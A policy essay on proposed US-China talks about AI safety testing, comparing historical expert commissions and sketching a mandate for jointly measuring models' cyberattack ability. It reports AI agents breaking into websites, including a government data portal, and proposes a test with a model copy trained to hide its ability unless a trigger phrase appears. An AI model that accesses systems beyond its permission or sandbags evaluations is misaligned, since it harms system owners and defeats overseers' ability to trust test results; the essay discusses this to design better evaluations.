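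Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

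None of these accounts mentions an exchange of testing methods, and it is unclear whether the new dialogue had its own session in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce.

The American specialists VOA interviewed before the meeting did not expect much. They hoped for a first exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each government's view of the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allowed.

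### What experts would have to agree

The most detailed list of possible results came from a left-leaning American think tank before the September talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, serious enough to justify slowing development
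- a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions, with a date for its next meeting
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The summit produced a version of the first item and a date for more talks. The working group would have come closest to an expert commission, because it could have included scientists, companies and safety organisations as well as officials. It would have explored a Chinese suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. The Center wanted a date for the group to meet, but did not propose a deadline for its report.

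The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, focused on companies' growing use of AI to do AI research. It wants the US and Chinese governments to develop matching guidelines for managing the risks. Under its broader plan for slowing such research when necessary, experts would first identify dangerous activities and set thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to safety work or to new uses of existing models. The two governments would also discuss technology for checking each other's compliance, and whether to use it themselves or rely on a third party.

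One of IFP's example thresholds is how much scores improve from one model to the next on tests that are still hard. Both countries would need to use the same test, and it would have to stay hard long enough to show a trend. Few tests do, so the guidelines would need a supply of new tests and a method for linking scores on the old tests to scores on the new ones.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. He instead recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and learns from the other. Experts would share ways of testing whether a model can, for example, discover a new pathogen or deliberately evade human control. China could also explain how it has run a compulsory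 registration and testing system without dramatically slowing its companies.

| Proposal | Question for experts | Deadline | Receiving body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | What counts as a "genuine security threat", and how each side uses tests and restrictions | A date to meet, but none to report | None named |
| IFP | How to manage the risks of automated AI research, and how to check compliance | None | None named |
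| Sheehan | How to test for dangerous new abilities | None | None, since each government would decide for itself |

None of the three proposals sets out a full mandate. This omission matters least for Sheehan's, because the exchange could be useful even if the experts never wrote a joint report. The other two call for agreed definitions or guidelines, so someone would eventually have to specify when the work was finished and who should act on it.

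The incident channel may need a technical agreement sooner. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

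If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese university's server during a test and left without damaging anything, Triolo's trigger would require a warning, but Chan's probably would not. A small group of experts could work through twenty or thirty such cases in a few months and recommend a rule to the officials who run the channel. The group would have a narrow question and an obvious body to report to, and its members would get some practice at agreeing on what is dangerous, though the rule would not be an evaluation standard.

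### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society argues that the American and Chinese governments would struggle to cooperate even if they wanted to. In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models have little authority, and the officials with authority can't test them. The Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

Most of the US government's expertise in testing advanced AI is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI test their models, but it can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because of earlier work for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has the president's support, but his staff is small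 and the Treasury has not traditionally worked on AI.

Nuclear risks are a partial exception. Since April 2024, the US national laboratories and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to find out whether the models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon.

China has no exact counterpart to CAISI. The Cyberspace Administration has real power because it clears generative AI services for public use and requires developers to submit security assessments, but the early rules dealt mainly with controlling information online. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes have more experience with dangerous AI abilities but no formal role in negotiations. Several of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does no testing itself. Another member, the Beijing Academy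 of Artificial Intelligence, would be an awkward partner because it is on an American trade blacklist.

Both governments have some of what they need in writing. A Chinese standards committee published a framework in September 2025 that grades AI risks, including hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Asia Society considers it a natural starting point for technical talks. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly, which would provide some of what the US government still lacks.

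The Asia Society's diagnosis is convincing, but a commission could work without closing the gap first. Its experts wouldn't need power over companies if officials who had that power set the question and received the answer. Similarly, most of the seismic experts who prepared the test ban worked for institutes that could not negotiate a treaty. Bessent and He could ask testers from CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory to apply one method to the same model and report to both officials by a fixed date. The officials would also have to say how much risk they could accept, which Washington failed to do before the 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests.

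CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, so a company could still refuse to include its unreleased model in a joint test, and Bessent might have no quick way to overrule it.

### Would sharing tests help a rival?

Bessent and Trump have drawn opposite conclusions from the American lead in AI. Bessent said in May that the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Trump said after the September summit that a country in the lead should not "open it up". Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* quotes him putting the lead at a year or more, while IFP estimates it at about eight months.

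IFP estimates that AI hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate, an eight-month lead puts American models ahead by a factor of roughly $2^{8/5}$, or about 3.0. If an exchange saved Chinese developers a month of work, the factor would fall to $2^{7/5}$, or about 2.6, which would be a real loss. Advice on scoring a test or choosing a sample size seems unlikely to save them that much time, but details of how to bring out a model's hidden abilities might.

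In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former officials who support the talks argue that Washington would also learn about China's advances, risks and weaknesses. Sheehan adds that the next breakthrough in testing may come from China. IFP would combine talks with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, because a longer lead would give the United States more time and a stronger negotiating position. The talks and the controls could interfere with each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

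A stronger objection is that dangerous material could leak. Sheehan acknowledges that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model can design a pathogen has to recognise a design that would work. Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody can measure safety as a single percentage, so officials would have to judge each technique separately.

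If technical exchanges are too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing. That would be safe but might add little, because the network of AI institutes has already published general guidance that anyone in China can read. The most useful details are often the most sensitive. Under an American executive order of June 2026, security agencies are developing a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, with a classified threshold for deciding which models need special attention. US officials could describe this process to their Chinese counterparts, but presumably could not share the test questions or the threshold.

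The Asia Society thinks that nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, since neither government wants such weapons to spread. Hacking is a harder subject because the United States accuses China of attacking its infrastructure and copying its AI models. On biological weapons, the experts could start by discussing how to check test questions and how many attempts to allow, without sharing the questions themselves.

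A third worry is that one side would use the talks to buy time. The Center for American Progress reports that critics worry China would not act in good faith and that nobody could monitor or enforce an agreement. Sheehan replies that the talks need not depend on trust. Experts can often tell from a long conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, though this doesn't guarantee that the other government will act. He would also walk away if China offered safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls.

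This argument supports an exchange of information well, but an open-ended negotiation less well. A government that does not intend to change anything can still send well-prepared experts, and a working group without a reporting date could meet for years. A joint test would be harder to fake, because if both teams had to produce scores and logs by a set date, each could see whether the other had done the work.

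### The limits each government has set

Trump ruled out slowing AI development in September, saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. His later promise of "joint guardrails" doesn't necessarily contradict this, because nobody has said what the guardrails would be.

China has stated its limits less officially. In early September its state television network published a post that many observers read as a list of conditions for the talks. The first demand was to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and the second was to apply any rules equally to American companies. According to the post, the United States should investigate its own developers, publish the rules it applies to them and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models.

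The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second condition. State prosecutors were investigating OpenAI, and the federal review of new models exempted Chinese models that anyone can download, so American companies faced stricter treatment. But the rules of that review were still secret in September, and the audits the Center cites, under an Illinois law, don't begin until 2028. A Chinese official could reasonably say the condition had not been met.

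The two countries are also likely to disagree about access to models. Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess the safety of a system they can't examine, but officials in Washington may interpret this as a request for American technology. American testers have less need to request access because they can download several of the best Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

For a first joint test, the two governments could avoid this dispute, as the network of AI institutes did, by testing one downloadable model from each country on harmless tasks. Such a test would fit Trump's stated limits because it would not slow development or open up a secret model, and it would treat both countries' companies alike, as Beijing demands. It would show whether American and Chinese testers could get the same score from the same model, but not whether either government would give the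 other access to its most advanced models.

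## What separates the adopted recommendations from the rest

Twelve groups met, and governments wrote the work of three into binding rules or accepted it as a way to comply with such rules. The table below omits the talks between the United States and China because the two countries have not yet appointed experts.

| Group | Question | Time | Who sat | Decision rule | Joint tests | Receiving body | Furthest step |
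|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test detection, 1958 | How to detect violations of a test ban | Seven weeks | Scientists from eight countries | Both sides agree | No | Nuclear powers | Basis for treaty talks |
| Technical Working Group 2, 1959 | How to detect underground tests (terms disputed) | Three weeks | American, British and Soviet scientists | All sides agree | No | Treaty negotiators | One agreed annex |
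| Seismic experts, 1976–1996 | How to design a monitoring network | Twenty years | Seismologists named by governments | Consensus on the main text | Three | Disarmament conference | Written into a treaty, and in use |
| Nuclear fuel study, 1977–1980 | Which fuel cycles limit the spread of weapons | Two years | Experts from 46 countries | Agreed text, no commitments | No | Participating governments | Noted |
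| Biological weapons study, 1992–1993 | Which measures could check compliance | Under two years | Government experts | Consensus | No | Parties to the convention | Basis for talks that failed |
| Driverless vehicles, 2019–2026 | What a vehicle must do, and how to check it | Several deadlines, some extended | Officials and industry | Differs by treaty | None reported | UN vehicle forum | Adopted as regulations |
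| UN cyber groups, 2004–2021 | How states should behave online | One to two years each | 15 to 25 government experts | Consensus | No | General Assembly | Voluntary norms |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2017 | What rules the weapons need | Renewed repeatedly | Delegates of any party | Consensus | No | Parties to the convention | Basis for drafting a text by 2028 |
| European code, 2024–2025 | How AI developers can meet their legal duties | Nine months | Thirteen independent experts | Experts decide after consultation | No | European Commission | Accepted as a way to comply with a law |
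| AI institutes, since 2024 | How to run and compare evaluations | No end date | Government testers | Agreement among members | Three | The members themselves | Voluntary guidance |
| UN advisory body, 2023–2024 | How to govern AI | One year | 39 individuals | Joint report | No | Secretary-General | A UN panel and a yearly dialogue |
| UN scientific panel and AI Safety Report | What scientists know about AI | One year per report | Scientists | Experts control the text | No | Governments | Noted |

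The seismic network, the vehicle rules and the European code got furthest toward adoption, but they aren't necessarily the best technical work. The European code, for example, still lets companies choose their own scoring.

### Three accounts of expert influence

In *Introduction* (1992), which opens a journal issue on experts in world politics, Haas defines an "epistemic community" as a network of specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for valid knowledge, and a policy aim. Haas argues that leaders turn to such networks when they are unsure what will happen or what their own interests are, often after a crisis. The experts' influence lasts if they become established in ministries and international organisations, but power and domestic politics still limit it.

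If Haas is right, experts should have had a lot of influence in 1958, when Washington had no agreed plan, and little in the nuclear fuel study, where governments already knew what they wanted. The Geneva scientists did end up choosing the threshold themselves, and the fuel experts changed hardly anyone's policy. The theory also helps to explain the failure of 1959. The American and Soviet scientists had no common test for deciding which seismic readings to trust, so in Haas's terms they were not one community.

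The claim about crises fits recent events less well. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that out-of-control agents became a prominent worry after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The American and Chinese governments then agreed on a channel for reporting incidents but did not ask a group of experts for advice.

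A second account comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), who argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that expert information influences decisions only if its intended users find it relevant, technically believable and fairly produced. A serious weakness in one respect can cancel out strength in the others. Trying to fix one weakness can also create another. For example, bringing officials into the work makes it more relevant but may make the science look political.

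The experts on the biological weapons study were competent and any party could take part, but they did not answer the question governments cared about most: whether verification would be good enough. The UN scientific panel has the opposite problem in the United States, where officials attacked the UN's authority and how it chose the panel's members before the panel had published anything.

The European code is harder to fit into this framework, because the Commission accepted it even though Meta and civil society groups attacked it from opposite sides. Cash and colleagues could reply that the Commission was the audience that mattered. But they don't say how much relevance, credibility or fairness is enough, so it is easy to blame any failure afterwards on too little of one of the three. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a 2003 journal article, makes the more cautious claim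 that efforts to use science are "more likely to be effective" when they strengthen all three. The original research covered water management, farming, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, where states had less reason to suspect one another of cheating. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* has since applied the framework to committees that are closer to the groups in the table.

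Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who took part in six international commissions, attributes a commission's success to a clear task, a good process and favourable timing (*Commission Diplomacy*, 2013). A broad mandate usually weakens a commission's impact. He recommends 12 to 15 members, including people who doubt the conclusion the commission's sponsors hope for, and considers two years more than enough for most subjects. He contrasts the Canberra Commission on eliminating nuclear weapons, which deliberately included sceptics, with a later, more like-minded commission under Hans Blix that had less impact.

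Evans was writing about independent panels of prominent people, so only the UN advisory body in the table closely matches his definition. Governments created two of the institutions it recommended within a year, though they dropped or weakened most of its other ideas. That is still more than Evans's argument would suggest for a body with 39 members and a very broad question. His two-year limit also doesn't apply to the seismic experts, who had to build and test a system as well as write about it.

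### Demand for the result

The three accounts and the earlier cases suggest seven conditions that might help governments adopt a recommendation. One is that a decision already depends on the experts' answer. This helped the European code, because the AI Act had set the date and assigned a regulator to judge the result. The seismic experts are a counterexample. They worked for seventeen years before the disarmament conference agreed to negotiate a ban, and their network still became part of the treaty.

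A scheduled conference does not guarantee a decision either, as the autonomous weapons experts found in November. The experts need a particular official who has to act on their answer. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, made a similar point about the US-China hotline, saying its value depends partly on "who sits at each end".

Legal or commercial consequences for ignoring the result separate the adopted recommendations from the rest better than any other condition. Carmakers risk losing foreign sales, and the vehicle rules became regulations. AI companies in the EU risk fines, and the European Commission accepted the voluntary code as a way to comply with the AI Act. Of the other ten groups, only the seismic experts got as far. Their success shows that such consequences aren't essential, since the treaty is not in force and its signatories pay for the network anyway.

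In the autonomous weapons talks, a country lost little by refusing to agree. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations. The result was two more years of talks, close to what Russia had asked for. The US-China dialogue has the same weakness. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement, and compares it to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Such measures can reduce misunderstandings, but a government could ignore a recommended test method without breaking any promise.

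### The question and the people

A narrow question about nuclear tests at high altitudes and in space helped Technical Working Group 1 agree in 1959, while Technical Working Group 2 argued about what its question was. The biological weapons study also had a fairly narrow question, but its report led to a failed negotiation. A narrow question makes agreement among experts easier, but governments may still care more about a broader question that nobody has answered.

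It also helps if governments' technical staff take part. The seismologists who designed the monitoring network often worked for the institutes that ran the stations, so they knew what was practical and could start building before a treaty existed. Government staff aren't essential, since thirteen independent experts wrote the European code without them. In 1959, including official scientists didn't prevent a split along national lines. Their participation probably helps most after the report, when someone has to carry out the tests.

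### Evidence, revision and secrets

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about the size of Soviet nuclear tests until the joint calibration explosions of 1988, which settled what discussion could not. The AI institutes have also run three joint tests and learned a great deal from them, but no government appears to require their methods. Officials can therefore learn from a joint test which method works and still have no reason to adopt it.

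The seismic group benefited because it could revise its design, while the negotiators of 1959 had no agreed way to correct the Geneva report. However, governments can also use revision to remove things they regret accepting, such as the wording on international law in the UN cyber talks. A commission's mandate should therefore require new evidence before anyone reopens an agreed procedure.

Protecting secrets made the 1958 compromise on air sampling possible. But the seismic experts made progress by sharing more data, which helped governments trust one another's readings. Secrecy matters most when an inspection could expose something valuable, such as a drug company's process or the inner workings of an AI model.

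*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties when one country tests another's model. The testers have to know that they were given the right model, and both sides have to keep their secrets. Even if those two problems were solved, the test would still have to measure what it claims to measure.

### Few cases and a common cause

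A simple calculation shows how little twelve cases can prove. Two groups had a strong legal or commercial incentive behind them, and both were among the three that went furthest. If the incentive made no difference, the chance of that happening would be:

$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{12}{2}} = \frac{3}{66} \approx 4.5\%$$

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were seven conditions to choose from. If each had the same 4.5% chance of matching by luck, and the conditions were independent, the chance of at least one such match would be $1 - (21/22)^7$, or about 28%. Even that figure is too low, because the conditions come partly from the same cases used to test them.

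The cases are not a random sample, because commissions that leave good records or fail dramatically attract more attention than those that governments forgot. The cases are also not independent of one another. VEREX's chairman went on to lead the biological weapons negotiations, and Yoshua Bengio worked on the European code, the Safety Report and the UN panel. The academic literature has a related bias. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on expert communities had concentrated on scientists and single cases, which makes it hard to know how often such groups fail.

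Political will may explain both why a commission gets a good mandate and why governments adopt its recommendations. Governments that want an agreement are more likely to ask a clear question, send good people, pay for tests and accept the answer. If so, copying the mandate without the political will would achieve little.

Two comparisons partly separate the effect of the arrangements from that of politics, because the politics were similar in each. The 1959 working groups served the same governments in the same year, and the one with the narrower task succeeded. In the EU, the code and the delayed standards for high-risk AI both came from the AI Act, but only the standards had to go through a consensus committee. Both comparisons are imperfect, because detecting tests in space didn't require inspectors on Soviet territory, and the delayed standards had to be much more precise than the code.

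The UN cyber groups, by contrast, kept the same format and consensus rule, yet they agreed on norms in 2015 and failed to reach agreement in 2017. The 2017 group also had a harder question, so its failure can't be blamed on politics alone.

A commission can also have influence that a table of adopted texts doesn't show. Olof Palme's disarmament commission had no immediate effect on Western policy in 1982, but Evans credits it with a major influence on Mikhail Gorbachev. The seismic experts made faster progress after Gorbachev came to power. If Evans is right, Palme's commission may have helped them succeed.

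The evidence is still good enough to choose between ways to write a mandate, though it is too weak to predict that a well-written one will lead governments to adopt the result. A revision date or a joint test is a small burden compared with a failed negotiation, and there is a plausible explanation of how each would help.

### An illustrative mandate for measuring cyberattack ability

In a hypothetical twelve-month mandate, experts would agree on how to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but would not decide what score is too dangerous.

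| Element | Terms | Case behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can separate testers measure the share of cyberattack tasks a model completes in a sealed network, and get matching scores? How often would the method miss a real ability? | The biological weapons experts listed strengths and weaknesses but no error rates |
| Members | Twelve testers, two from each of six governments, including the United States, China and the EU | The seismic experts' institutes could carry out what they recommended |
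| Reference models | Three downloadable models of different strength, at least one American and one Chinese, and an altered copy that hides its ability | The AI institutes avoided access disputes by using downloadable models, and the 1958 experts spent too little time on evasion |
| Elicitation budget | Five attempts per task, the same tools and computing allowance for every team, and 20 working days. Each team then makes a separate best effort and reports what it changed | Five attempts removed most of the avoidable uncertainty in the institutes' hacking tests, and the European code suggests 20 days |
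| Secret test items | 100 shared tasks from published training exercises. The American and Chinese teams also keep 100 secret tasks each and exchange only scores, settings and margins of error | The 1988 explosions let each side calibrate its measurements |
| Decision rule | Eight of the twelve members must agree. If they don't, the competing versions go forward on time | The autonomous weapons group deleted disputed text to meet its deadline |
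| Dissent | Signed and published, with the measurement that would change the dissenter's mind | The UN panel's readers can't tell who disagreed with what |
| Revision date | Six months after the report, or within a month if new data change a reference score by more than the agreed margin | The 1958 report was in trouble within five months |
| Receiving body | A named minister in each government, who must reply in writing within 90 days. The EU's AI Office also decides whether the method meets the European code | The code succeeded partly because a regulator was ready to use it |

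The experts would need to know how closely two teams' scores should match. Suppose both teams give the same model $n$ tasks and make $k$ independent attempts at each. If their methods are really the same, then at 95% confidence their average scores should differ by no more than about:

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{2nk}}$$

The margin assumes the worst case, in which the model has an even chance of completing each task. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, it is 6.2 percentage points. With one attempt it would be 13.9 points, which could hide a serious difference in method. If the gap is larger than the margin, the teams compare code and logs, as the AI institutes did after their maths test. Occasionally they will investigate a gap that was due to chance, but that takes only a few days.

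The secret tasks are harder to compare because neither side can see the other's, but the reference models help. Suppose one of them completes 40% of the American tasks and 55% of the Chinese ones. Its odds of success are 0.67 on the American set and 1.22 on the Chinese set, so the Chinese set is easier by a factor of 1.83. If a new model then completes 70% of the Chinese tasks, its odds are 2.33. Dividing by 1.83 gives odds of 1.27 on the American set, so the new model should complete about 56% of those tasks.

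That estimate holds only if the Chinese set is easier by the same factor for strong and weak models. The experts can check this assumption with the other reference models. If the factor differs a lot from model to model, the two sets probably measure different skills and no conversion will make the scores comparable. The experts would have to report that, even though it would disappoint the ministers.

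The altered copy tests whether the method can find an ability that someone has tried to hide. One team trains the copy to do badly unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, and the other teams try to measure its real ability without knowing the phrase. If they fail, governments learn that a low score is weak evidence of safety. Success would be less informative, because the exercise would cover only one kind of concealment.

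The decision rule would let the other members approve a method that both the American and Chinese governments rejected, because those two countries' members would have only four votes between them. The report would then be on time but would cover few of the leading models. Giving either country a veto would be worse, because that country could prevent the others from publishing the test results. Under this mandate, either country could still refuse to adopt the method, but it would have to explain why.

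Companies would have no vote either, though the experts would need their advice on tools and settings. Morse and colleagues proposed that the UN scientific panel have an industry council, which could add a footnote to the panel's report if its members agreed unanimously. The same arrangement would work here, because it would let companies point out a technical mistake without letting any single company delay the report.

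The twelve months would end before anyone had tested a secret, unreleased model. A later mandate could try such a test on secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this technology to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-equipped government.
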